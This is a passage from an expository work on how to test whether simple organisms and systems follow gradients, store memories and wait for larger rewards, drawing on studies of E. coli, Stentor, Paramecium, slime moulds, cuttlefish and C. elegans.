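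Following a gradient, the lowest of the three capacities, sometimes requires memory, the next one up. The agent on the grid needed no memory because it could smell four neighbouring cells at once. *E. coli* can measure a concentration only where it is, so it has to move and remember earlier measurements. Some bacteria are more like the agent. According to *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients*, single bacteria crawling on a surface can compare concentrations across their own length, and *The type IV pilus steering committee* adds that this kind of sensing does not depend on movement.

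A system can pass the test and still have memory, so a tester should record how the system detects the gradient and how long its memory lasts. That duration can depend on a single gene. Segall and colleagues found that *E. coli* with a defective *cheZ* gene responded to events at least 40 seconds in the past, ten times as far back as normal cells.

### How well bacteria use what they sense

Mattingly and colleagues measured signalling inside single cells and found that, in shallow gradients, *E. coli* captures only about 1 per cent of the information that arriving molecules carry about whether conditions are improving. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. The share captured rises to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient they considered, partly because even a poor sensor can detect the direction of a steep gradient. Their paper, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy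 is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (*Nature Physics*, January 2026), contradicts Berg and Purcell's 1977 argument that bacteria sense gradients almost as accurately as physics allows, given that molecules reach the cell at random.

*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) summarises simulations in which an ideal cell, with about a hundred times as much information as *E. coli*, climbed the gradient only a few times faster. The drift speed v, or average speed up the gradient, is limited by v² ≤ 2Dİ, where İ is the information the cell uses per second and D measures how quickly random swimming disperses cells. If D is unchanged, a hundred times as much information raises the speed limit only tenfold. Mattingly and colleagues had earlier found that *E. coli* climbs close to the limit for the information it has, about 0.01 bits per second in a centimetre-long gradient.

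Endres argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that running and tumbling makes noise less harmful. In a shallow gradient, errors lengthen some runs and shorten others, and these effects cancel on average. A cell that steers lacks this protection because heading errors in either direction slow its progress. Endres assumes that the noise is independent of the signal and adds to it, so the argument may fail in steep gradients.

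Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, give information a larger role. In their models of shallow gradients, performance depends entirely on two flows of information: from the surroundings to the cell's internal signal, and from that signal through the cell's movement back to what it senses next. Simulated *E. coli* matched this prediction without any parameters being adjusted. But when a cell reacted too strongly to its internal signal, it navigated badly even though both flows were high. On either account, a tester can't use a sensor's accuracy to infer how well a system climbs a gradient, and has to test the system while it moves.

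The trial should also cover several gradients and durations. Das and ten Wolde's model cell overshoots the peak if the gradient is too steep. Simulated cells in *Drift and behavior of E. coli cells* (2017) stalled at the concentration where their receptors ran out of places for methyl groups. Clark and Grant calculated in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise* (2005) that a bacterium tuned only to stay near peaks would at first drift down the gradient, so it would fail a short trial and pass a long one. The response that Segall and colleagues measured closely matches a compromise between climbing quickly and staying at the top.

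### Frog cells and oil droplets

Xenobots are clusters of frog embryo cells that researchers shape into small moving bodies, driven by beating hairs or by muscle. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), the four scientists who developed them give separate views of their abilities. Sam Kriegman writes that the xenobots reported up to then had no known mechanism linking sensing to movement. Their motion fits a model of motors that run blindly. Some xenobots seem to turn around on purpose, or to return to an object several times as if inspecting it, but a bundle of such motors does the same when something tips it into a new position. Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, compares their hairs and muscles to windup toys.

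Levin, another of the four, says that work to establish the xenobots' degree of agency was still under way, and that people are poor at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar bodies. Fields and Levin also object to assuming the lowest plausible level of agency, and would rather compare descriptions by how much prediction and control they give. The blind-motor model is still ahead by that standard, because it produces the apparent inspections without any sensing. Moving the object and checking whether the turns follow it could change this. The object would have to stay out of reach, since a collision could itself tip the xenobot over.

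Chemotactic droplets are harder to classify because they do respond to gradients. A chemical in the water can change an oil droplet's surface tension more on one side than on the other, which pulls liquid along the surface and moves the droplet. The droplet would pass the tests with a uniform field, a reversed gradient and a moved source. But a tester can't disable its sensor and leave its motor running, because the same surface does both jobs. It also needs no memory to compare concentrations, since both of its sides are in the gradient at once. Anyone who requires sensing to be separate from propulsion will class the droplet with the ball on the hillside, though the choice makes little difference to predicting where it will end up.

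### As far as the nearest peak

A system that passes these tests should reach the nearest peak of whatever it follows, under conditions like those of the trial. The conditions matter even for *E. coli*. In a gel full of traps, according to *Optimal chemotactic navigation in disordered landscapes* (2025), cells climb best when their natural run time matches the time they can swim before hitting a trap. Cells with shorter runs don't make full use of the open space. Those with longer runs get stuck after about the same time whichever way they are going, so their runs up and down the gradient last almost equally long.

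Passing this test gives no reason to expect the system to leave a low peak for a higher one. Li and colleagues created two equal peaks on opposite sides of their ring, with a stretch of low concentration between them, and gathered most of the cells at one peak. The cells gradually spread until about half were at each peak. They crossed the low stretch by chance, through a series of random runs.

The rate at which cells cross between peaks by random movement follows a formula from chemistry, r = r₀e^(−ΔU), where r₀ is the rate of attempts and ΔU is the height of the barrier relative to the strength of the random movement. Each increase of 1 in ΔU divides the rate by about 2.7. As the formula predicts, crossings became rarer when the experimenters raised the barrier by lowering the concentration between the peaks. A tester who sees a few cells escape from a low peak should therefore raise the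 barrier and count again before concluding that the cells do more than follow the gradient.

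## Testing whether a system stores and uses memory

A gradient-follower leaves a low peak only by luck, but a system that remembers where it has been can do better. To find out whether a system remembers anything, a tester gives two systems of the same kind different histories and then the same input. If they act differently, some trace of the past is still affecting them.

*E. coli* passes this test both when it swims, using its few seconds of chemical memory, and when it grows. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes how Josiah Kratz and colleagues tracked single cells as their food supply switched between rich and poor. Cells that had experienced rapid switching adapted better than cells from steadier conditions.

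Passing a memory test can show very little, however. A mouse that has just eaten ignores cheese that a hungry mouse would take, so on a broad definition its full stomach is a memory of the meal. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) raise a similar difficulty about learning in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. Defining learning as any lasting, adaptive change in behaviour caused by experience would also include growing up and changes in motivation. A tester therefore also needs to find out how long the memory trace lasts, how much it holds and whether new experience can overwrite it.

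Repeating the test after longer and longer gaps shows how long the trace lasts, though a single number may not describe this. If a trace halves every hour, about a thousandth remains after ten hours. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the trace after ten hours is still a tenth of what it was after one. In *Multi-timescale adaptation and emergent learning in single bacterial cells*, Kratz proposes that *E. coli* adjusts its growth using a memory that fades in this slower way, because its ribosomes, which make its proteins, readjust at many different speeds.

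The tester measures capacity by counting the histories that lead to distinguishable actions. If N histories lead to N distinguishable actions, the system must have stored at least log₂N bits, so eight such histories require at least three bits. To check for overwriting, the tester teaches the system the opposite lesson and measures how long the old behaviour persists.

Each kind of memory also needs its own control:

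| Kind of memory | Test | What else could explain a pass | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief trace | Change the input suddenly, then hold it steady | The disturbance itself | Make the same disturbance without changing the input |
| Habituation | Repeat a harmless stimulus | Fatigue | Present a new stimulus, then the old one again |
| Association | Present a neutral event just before an important one | General arousal | Present both events equally often, but apart |
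| Recall of a place or event | Offer a choice that depends on what happened earlier | A cue that is still there | Move the system to a clean copy of the site |

### Habituation and fatigue

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped pond cell visible to the naked eye. According to UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026), it contracts when jolted but stops doing so after repeated jolts. This is habituation, a learned decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. It helps the cell, which can't feed while contracted.

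A tired cell would also stop contracting. One control is to tap harder. A habituated *Stentor* still contracts at a harder tap, so it has not lost the ability, but its sensor might have become less sensitive. A stricter control uses a different kind of stimulus. If an animal has stopped responding to a sound, the tester flashes a light and then repeats the sound without any extra rest. If the animal now responds to the sound, neither its ears nor its muscles had worn out.

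A single stored number is enough for simple habituation. Suppose each tap adds 1.2 to a quantity inside the cell, half of the quantity drains away before the next tap, and the cell contracts only if the tap is stronger than what is left. Just before four successive taps of strength 1, the quantity is 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the cell contracts at the first three taps and ignores the fourth. A tap of strength 2 would still make it contract. If the tester skips the fifth tap, the quantity falls to 0.56 before the sixth, and the cell contracts again.

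After a rest long enough for the response to recover, real *Stentor* cells habituate faster to a second series of taps than they did to the first, which this model can't fully explain. If the recovery was complete, the quantity in the model has drained away, so the cell must also keep a trace that fades more slowly. A tester who stopped once the response had recovered would wrongly conclude that the cell had forgotten everything.

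UCSF compares the molecular machinery behind learning in the single-celled Stentor to that of neurons, but the resemblance is limited. Drugs that block protein production tend to impair lasting memory in animals, but *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that two such drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, accelerated habituation in Stentor.

The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described more elaborate behaviour in another species, *Stentor roeseli*, in 1906. When he irritated a cell repeatedly, it bent away, changed the beating of its hairs, contracted, and finally detached and swam off. Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce this in 1967, but they could not obtain *S. roeseli* and had used *S. coeruleus*, which readily swims off. Specialists came to dismiss Jennings's finding after this failure.

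Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, repeated the work with the right species, squirting plastic beads at the cells. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but its order was clear. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. Bending or a change in ciliary beat came before contraction in 40 of 44 cases, when about 22 would be expected by chance.

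The final choice seems to use no memory. If a cell detaches with probability p after each contraction, the share of cells still attached after k contractions is (1 − p)ᵏ. The data fit this curve closely with p = 0.50. On this model, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to detach after its next contraction than one that has contracted once.

The order of the earlier steps suggests a trace of past irritation, but the beads came in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to its build-up over several pulses. If so, the later pulses were not the same input as the earlier ones, and the sequence would not show memory. Rinsing the cells between pulses would help to distinguish memory from a reaction to accumulated poison.

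### Association and general arousal

In Pavlovian conditioning, a neutral event comes to trigger a response because it reliably predicts something that matters to the animal. A dog salivates at a bell that has regularly come before food. The memory of such a pairing can prepare a system for something that has not happened yet.

An animal that has just had several electric shocks may jump at any sound, whether or not it has learned that the sound predicts a shock. The tester therefore gives a second group the same number of sounds and shocks, but never a sound close to a shock. Both groups should be about equally jumpy, so a stronger response to the sound in the group that got them paired suggests that it learned the association.

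Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single cell can learn an association. In the prevailing theory, conditioning results from changes in the connections between neurons, which a single cell does not have.

Gershman and colleagues review the experiments of Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who trained the single-celled *Paramecium* in the 1950s. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, into a dish of the cells for 15 seconds at a time. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before training. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change. The memory lasted three hours after widely spaced trials but not after trials close together. In later experiments it lasted up to 12 hours.

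Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected that the training might have left bacteria where the wire had been, rather than changing the cells. Gelber replied that she stirred the dish between trials. Katz and Deterline then reproduced her result, but the response vanished when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial. They concluded that leftover bacteria had been attracting the cells. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spread the food around, so the wire no longer predicted it, and that animals also lose a learned response when a cue stops predicting food. The planarian researcher James McConnell suggested that the stirring itself might have disrupted the response, just as a well-trained rat might not run a maze right after being shaken.

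Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's demonstration convincing. Her cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which counts against leftover bacteria as the explanation, because darkness would not have hidden any chemicals that bacteria gave off. But neither of the two control groups in her first experiments received extra bacteria, so those experiments can't rule out a lasting effect of the bacteria alone. A group that met bacteria and wire at separate times would have tested for this. Moving the trained cells to a fresh dish would have avoided the argument about stirring, because any leftovers would have stayed behind.

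Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, did include the unpaired control. They exposed single cells to a vibration from a loudspeaker, followed by an electric shock. The cells increasingly jerked backwards at the vibration, before the shock arrived. Cells that received vibrations and shocks at the same intervals, but unpaired, showed no sustained increase. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* adds that trained cells retained the response for at least 24 hours, lost it when the vibration kept coming without a shock, and could then relearn it. The cells also seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz vibration from a 500-hertz one. This is stronger evidence than Gelber's, though other experiments that used shock or heat on ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, found no association.

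Another control is to change which action works. *Paramecium* gets faster with practice at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards, which looks like learning from success. But according to Gershman and colleagues, Hinkle and Wood found in 1994 that *Stentor* cells swam downwards more often with practice even when the exit was at the top.

More recent experiments have strengthened the case for learning in single cells. In 2026, researchers gave *Stentor coeruleus* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. According to Refractor, the response to the weak tap rose and then faded. The rise would be expected from conditioning, and the fading may be habituation to the whole sequence.

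Some cells may also learn when to expect an event. Scientific American describes a 2008 experiment in which a slime mould learned to anticipate regular puffs of air. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that anticipation affects how an amoeba moves. A tester can check for this by leaving out one event in the series. If the system still responds on schedule, it is not reacting to the event itself.

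Even an animal with neurons can give inconsistent results. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) exposed unfed roundworms to butanone, a smell that normally attracts them. Afterwards, the worms strongly avoided butanone in some trials and were more attracted to it than before in others. Worms exposed only to the solvent remained attracted to butanone in every trial. Someone who ran only one trial could have reported either result.

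### Conditioning in gene networks

A gene network is a set of genes that switch one another on and off. Fields and Levin say such networks can learn, and Biswas and colleagues tested this in computer simulations. They looked for one gene whose activation triggered a response in the network and another whose activation did not. In some simulated networks, activating both together enabled the second to trigger the response by itself. This is Pavlovian conditioning, and it happened without any change to the equations that described the network.

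A small circuit shows how this is possible. Suppose a gene M comes on only when signals A and B arrive together, and then keeps itself on. The response occurs if A is present, or if B is present while M is on. At first, only A triggers the response. After one pairing, M stays on, so B alone also triggers it. If A and B arrive at different times, M stays off, so the circuit passes the unpaired control too. It stores one bit and can't unlearn the association, because nothing switches M off.

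Simulations of this kind show that fixed wiring can support conditioning. Finding out whether living cells use such wiring this way requires the same test on real cells. One approach is to build the circuits. *Engineering Basal Cognition* deals with minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitization (a response that grows after stimulation) and the difference between spaced and massed training.

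### A slime mould in a trap

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with many nuclei, has to recall places to escape a trap much like the cup on the grid. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) put a U-shaped piece of acetate between the organism and a well of sugar solution in a dish of agar jelly. The organism could not cross the dry acetate, but the sugar spread through the jelly underneath and drew it straight into the trap. The slime mould leaves a mat of slime behind as it crawls, and it avoids this slime when it can.

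On blank agar, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. Reid and colleagues put another 24 on agar that a different slime mould had crawled over for 48 hours, where the existing slime masked each organism's own trail. Only 8 of them reached the sugar, and this group spent almost ten times as long as the blank-agar group going back over ground they had already explored.

The slime that masked the trails is unlikely to have simply hampered the slime moulds. Their average speed was about the same on both surfaces, and when Reid and colleagues removed the trap, they found no significant difference in how long the organisms took to reach the sugar, with only one failure on each surface. A third of the slime moulds escaped the trap even with their trails masked, so a single escape would have been poor evidence of memory.

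The trail marks only where the organism has been, and some insects remember more than that. A desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* counts its steps and tracks its turns on the way out, keeping a running total that gives it the direct line home. Ants, bees and wasps also learn routes by their landmarks.

To show that a system recalls a particular event, a test should also present the event only once, leave no cue to it afterward, and make the right choice depend on what the event was. The simulated agents that solved the passive T-maze passed a test of this kind.

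### A trail as memory

It is debatable whether the trail counts as the slime mould's own memory. If a tester puts two slime moulds with different pasts on identical clean agar, neither has a trail to guide it. The basic test therefore detects this memory only if the system tested includes the dish as well as the organism. The definition of learning in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* would also exclude the trail, because it requires a change in the system's internal state. Both points fit Reid and colleagues' description of the trail as an externalized memory and the slime mould as a reactive organism.

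Man Without Qualities' *Slime Mould, Extended Mind and Stigmergy* (2012) rejects the stronger idea that the trail is literally part of a mind. It prefers the term "stigmergy", which means that marks left in the surroundings guide later action. Ants' scent trails work this way, and one ant can use a trail that another laid. Reid and colleagues treat such trails as the memory of the whole colony.

When an animal avoids places it has visited, a tester can't immediately tell where the record of those visits is stored. *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions*, by Reid, Beekman and colleagues, lists systematic search, remembered places and marks left behind as possible explanations, alone or in combination. The tester can move the animal to a clean copy of the site partway through the test, which removes the marks but leaves any internal memory intact.

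The slime mould appears to have internal memory as well. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, tubes in its body that are near food thicken while others shrink, which leaves a record of where the food was. This record would move with the organism to a new dish.

For someone who relies on the system, where the trace is matters more than whose memory it is. Reid and colleagues reduced the success rate from 96 to 33 per cent without touching the organism, and wiping away the trail as it formed should have a similar effect. Graders who credit the slime mould with escaping from traps should therefore state that it needs a clean, undisturbed surface. External memory also has advantages, since the system doesn't have to carry it and other people can inspect or correct it.

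### What a designer gains and risks

The main benefit of memory to a designer is that the system can be trained. Levin notes that a trainer using rewards and punishments does not need to know how the system changes itself in response, whereas changing the behaviour of a mechanical clock requires detailed knowledge of its workings. The designer also does not need to repeat an instruction while the memory trace lasts. Gelber's results suggest that lessons should be spaced out, at least for *Paramecium*. Some memories survive drastic damage. Levin describes trained flatworms whose severed tails grew new heads and brains and still retained what the worms had learned.

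Memory is useful only while the past is a guide to the present. A *Stentor* that has learned to ignore a tap may also ignore a predator that touches it equally hard. A desert ant that someone moves will follow its running total of distance and direction to a spot where there is no nest. In both cases the memory was accurate when it formed but no longer fits the situation.

Other memories are false from the start. An animal that happens to fall ill after eating a new, harmless food may avoid that food for a long time, and so not find out that it was wrong. A tester can look for this by pairing two unrelated events a few times, then presenting them independently and counting how many trials the system takes to stop treating one as a sign of the other.

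A third party can also plant a trace. Reid and colleagues gave slime moulds a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with identical food at both ends. One arm carried slime from another culture, and 39 of 40 avoided it, although they had never been there. When both arms carried slime, they showed no preference and went ahead. Anyone who can write to a system's external memory can mislead it, whether that memory is slime on agar or the saved notes of a language-model agent.

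Planting an internal trace is harder but may be possible. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment in which injecting RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones transferred a heightened withdrawal reflex. They also report that careful attempts to replicate older claims of memory transfer in flatworms and rodents had failed. A stronger reflex is far less specific than the memory of a place or an event.

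Memory also affects every later test. A mouse that has already found its way round a sheet of glass may repeat the route from habit, so a second trial may not show whether it can work out a detour. The tester needs either a mouse that has never encountered the glass or a barrier of a new shape.

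## Testing whether a system will wait for a larger reward

A system may remember that a larger reward will come later and still take a smaller one now. A waiting test measures how long the system will wait for a given gain. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) sets three conditions for such a test. The subject must know of at least two options and be able to get either. It must value both but prefer one if all else is equal. The preferred option must take more time or effort to get.

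These conditions exclude a popular task in which an animal has to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder to get the food inside. The animal must stop itself from reaching straight for the food, but it isn't choosing between less food now and more food later. Bumping into the cylinder therefore shows poor control of reaching rather than impatience.

### Four ways to offer the choice

In a choice test, the subject picks between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and cannot change its mind. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical version, in which one lever gives a rat one food pellet immediately and another gives it two pellets after 3 seconds. On many trials only one lever is available, so the rat learns what each does.

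The other main procedures let the subject give up partway. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow at any point or get two by waiting. In an accumulation test, pieces of food arrive within reach one by one, and the trial ends when the subject takes any of them. In an exchange test, the subject holds the lesser reward during the delay and then trades it for the better one. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, suggest that exchange may be harder because the subject feels it is losing something it already has. The exchange test also takes a lot of training, and an animal that has not learned to trade will fail however patient it is.

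A choice test can make a subject look more patient than it is, since a monkey may point at the larger pile of food only because it is larger. The hybrid delay task checks for this by adding a wait after the choice. If the subject picks the larger reward, the pieces accumulate until it eats one. Beran reports that capuchin monkeys often picked the larger reward and then started eating before they had as much as the smaller reward would have given them. Chimpanzees more often waited for the full amount.

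### Indifference points and preference reversal

To measure patience, a tester looks for the indifference point, where the subject chooses the two options equally often. In the psychologist James Mazur's procedure, the tester fixes both rewards and one delay, then adjusts the other delay until the choices split evenly.

Suppose a rat is indifferent between two pellets now and four pellets after 4 seconds. For this rat, a 4-second delay halves the value of the larger reward. The tester repeats the procedure with other delays and fits a curve to the results. Mazur's hyperbolic formula is

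V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the present value of the reward, A its amount, D the delay and k the steepness of the discounting. For our rat, 2 = 4/(1 + 4k), so k is 0.25 per second. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same factor for every second of delay, fits this one point equally well, with a factor of 0.841.

A second indifference point can distinguish the two formulas. If the two pellets come after 10 seconds instead of immediately, the hyperbolic formula predicts that the rat will be indifferent when the four pellets come after 24 seconds, while the exponential formula predicts 14 seconds. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* uses the same principle to test how a simulated agent discounts. If we plot the larger reward's delay at indifference against the smaller reward's delay, the slope is 1 for exponential discounting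 and the ratio of the rewards, here 2, for hyperbolic discounting.

The formulas also disagree about what happens as both rewards draw near. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* uses the example of two pellets after 3 seconds or four after 15. If we add the same extra wait to both, the rat with k = 0.25 values them as follows:

| Wait for two pellets | Wait for four pellets | Value of two | Value of four | Choice |
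|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 s | 35 s | 0.30 | 0.41 | Four |
| 8 s | 20 s | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 3 s | 15 s | 1.14 | 0.84 | Two |

The rat prefers the larger reward when both rewards are far off, but switches to the smaller one when it is less than 8 seconds away. An exponential discounter's preference never reverses. With a discount factor of 0.841 per second, four pellets that arrive 12 seconds after two pellets are worth a quarter as much as the two, however far off both rewards are.

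*Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* notes that preference reversal is common in humans and animals. A rat may therefore pass a test in which it must commit to its choice 23 seconds ahead, then fail one in which it can change its mind. A tester should fit both hyperbolic and exponential curves to the choices, because the hyperbolic curve does not always fit best. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, an exponential curve described the choices of three monkeys better in 85 per cent of cases, though both curves came close.

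### Rats and pigeons

Rats usually wait only seconds for a larger reward. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, rats chose between an immediate reward and one delayed by up to 16 seconds, and picked each about equally often when the delay was 8 seconds. The discount curve was apparently based on eight rats, judging from the statistics.

Whether a rat is wrong not to wait for a larger reward depends on how the tester counts rewards. *Effect of Schedule-Induced Behavior on Responses of Spontaneously Hypertensive and Wistar–Kyoto Rats* describes a test in which rats chose between one pellet immediately and three after a delay that rose to 36 seconds over 14 sessions. A 10-second pause followed either reward. Each session ended after 60 choices, so a rat that always waited would get 180 pellets instead of 60.

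But a rat may be trying to get as much food per second as it can. If we ignore the time it takes to press a lever and eat, the small reward gives one pellet every 10 seconds, and the large one gives three every 10 + D seconds. Once D is more than 20 seconds, the small reward gives food faster. In general, a reward A after a delay D and before a pause T gives food at a rate of A/(T + D), which has the same shape as Mazur's formula with k = 1/T. An animal that maximises its rate of intake can therefore produce a hyperbolic curve.

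Testers often lengthen the pause after the smaller reward so that every trial takes equally long and waiting always gives more food. Even then, a rat that chooses the smaller reward may be bad at timing rather than impatient. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* discusses the idea that animals underestimate the pause after a reward, so the smaller reward seems to come more often than it does. This idea is supported by evidence that animals discounted delayed rewards less when a signal marked the pause or a small reward came at the end of it. They also tend to come closer to the best long-term rate of reward when foraging than in choice tests.

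Pigeons, like rats, generally wait only a few seconds for food, and they will do much more work if they can put it off. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment by Mazur in which pigeons could peck 5 times after 6 seconds or more times after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to start later.

### Apes and birds

Apes can wait minutes for a larger reward. *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* reports choices by 38 apes between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. Chimpanzees chose to wait on 64 per cent of trials when the delay was one minute and 55 per cent when it was two, and bonobos on 55 and 47 per cent. In an accumulation test that Miller and colleagues review, chimpanzees waited for 36 pieces of food arriving up to 17 seconds apart, which takes about ten minutes at the longest interval.

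The longest recorded waits can be misleading. In exchange tests, one carrion crow waited 10 minutes for better food and one African grey parrot waited 15. But the parrot's trainers had taught it to obey the command "wait", and other grey parrots could not wait more than a few seconds. Miller and colleagues note that such records often come from one or two animals on a few trials. They recommend also reporting how the whole group does at a short delay, before the less patient animals drop out.

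The kind of reward also affects whether an animal will wait. At a delay of 2 seconds, crows were almost 15 times as likely to exchange for better food as for more of the same food. A tester who offered them only larger portions might have concluded that crows can't wait.

Humans could also fail a test of waiting for a larger reward. According to *What animals do not do or fail to find*, Rosati and colleagues offered chimpanzees and humans a small amount of food immediately or a larger amount after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited 70 per cent of the time and the humans only 20 per cent. People were more willing to wait when the reward was money.

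### Cuttlefish

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test. Each cuttlefish saw food in two chambers. It could eat a piece of king prawn from one immediately, or wait for the other to open and eat a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. If it approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in 10-second steps.

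All six cuttlefish that took part waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*. The more patient animals were also quicker to learn which of two markers meant food, and to relearn when the researchers switched them. With only six animals, this is weak evidence of a link between patience and learning.

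The training might have taught the cuttlefish only to sit still in front of food. To check, the researchers included a door that never opened. Each kind of door had its own symbol, according to Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*. If the animals had only learned to sit still, they should also have waited for a shrimp they could never reach. But the article reports that they waited if they knew the door would open after a delay, which suggests that they were waiting to get the shrimp.

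Some cuttlefish turned away from the prawn, as if to avoid temptation. The evidence for this kind of self-distraction is better in chimpanzees. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys. They played with the toys more when they could reach the food than when they could only see it, which suggests that they were using the toys to help them wait.

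In The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self control like chimps and crows*, Schnell attributes the cuttlefish's patience to how they forage. They spend long periods motionless and camouflaged, then come out briefly to hunt. By waiting for better prey, they may get more from each hunt and spend less time exposed to predators. This would explain why the ability evolved in an animal that is not social and lives only about two years.

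### A worm that passes up food

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, also turns down food. In *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025) put 50 worms in arenas 30 millimetres across, each with 19 small patches of bacteria about 20 times more dilute than the food the worms had grown up on. Each worm came across a patch about eight times in an hour of filming. Its visits lasted either less than two minutes or much longer, and the long visits tended to come later. For about the first ten minutes, the worms were on food no more often than they would have been by chance.

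Worms slow down when they reach food, and these worms slowed even at patches they soon left. They had therefore noticed the food in the first patches before moving on.

Haley and colleagues then tested 443 worms at 12 densities of bacteria. The worms settled almost immediately on patches about as dense as they were used to, and never settled on the thinnest patches, which they apparently could not detect. At densities in between, they made an average of 4.8 to 18.7 brief visits before settling, depending on the density. Even worms in an arena with a single patch left it and came back several times before staying.

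To find out what determined each decision, Haley and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability p that a worm stays on a patch:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here z is a weighted sum of four quantities, plus a constant. A worm was more likely to stay if the current patch was dense or if the worm had gone a long time without food. It was less likely to stay if the last patch it had met, or the last one it had fed on, was dense. Without refitting, the formula also predicted the behaviour of 198 other worms in arenas with patches of mixed density, more accurately than a version that ignored past patches.

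Haley and colleagues conclude that the worms were "knowingly" (their quotation marks) passing up food for the chance of something better, and compare this to delayed gratification. The behavior doesn't fully meet Beran's conditions for delayed gratification. In most of the arenas every patch was equally thin, so a worm that left one gave up food without getting anything better. The worm also didn't have two known options, only the patch in front of it and past experience of richer food.

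### Simpler explanations of the worm's behaviour

A worm could produce the same behaviour by following a simple foraging rule of leaving any patch that gives less food per minute than its recent average. Suppose a thin patch gives 0.1 units of food per minute, and a rich one gives 10 units in 10 minutes but takes 20 minutes to find. A worm that feeds only on rich patches gets 10/30, or 0.33 units per minute, so it should skip the thin ones. If rich patches take two hours to find, it gets only 10/130, or 0.08 units per minute, and should accept thin ones too.

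The worm can follow this rule by storing a single number, a running average of what it has been eating, without expecting any particular future meal. A worm coming from dense food starts with a high average and rejects thin patches. The average falls as it searches, until a thin patch is good enough. This would explain why worms refuse even the only patch in the arena and later accept it. Haley and colleagues also find the behaviour consistent with optimal foraging theory, which predicts that animals forage to maximise their energy intake over time.

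Hunger matters, because worms that had gone without food for three hours settled immediately, even on very dilute patches. But a formula that used only the current density and the time since feeding underestimated how long well-fed worms would wait before settling. A reviewer of the paper by Haley and colleagues suggested that a worm has a memory of what it has sensed and a level of satiety, both of which rise when it is on food and fall when it is not. Haley and colleagues agreed that worms probably do not store the exact quantities in their formula. The reviewer's proposal is close to a running average and would be a plausible way for a worm to keep one.

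Some other explanations can be set aside:

- Stress from being moved to the arena could have kept the worms from feeding at first. But in two-hour recordings, the time since the worm last fed affected its decisions, while the time since the move had no significant effect.
- Poor timing can't explain the refusals, because the worms had no fixed delay to judge.
- Failure to hold back would make a worm accept food too early. Mutants with defective sensory neurons did settle immediately on thin patches, which suggests that a worm needs to judge how dense a patch is in order to refuse it.

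Training history is harder to exclude. Nobody trained the worms to refuse food, but they had always lived on dense bacteria. If the running average explains the refusal, worms raised on sparse bacteria should accept sparse patches from the start. Haley and colleagues say this would be difficult to test because the bacteria would have to grow exactly as fast as the worms ate them.

The averaging rule therefore seems the best explanation so far, but a simple mechanism can still produce a real capacity. *E. coli*, for example, has a memory that consists of methyl groups on its receptors. Similarly, a worm that skips poor food because of a running average still forgoes a small gain, and it will eat more as a result where rich patches are common. Haley and colleagues suggest that delayed gratification may require less complex cognition than people had assumed, or that the worm's cognition may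 be more complex.

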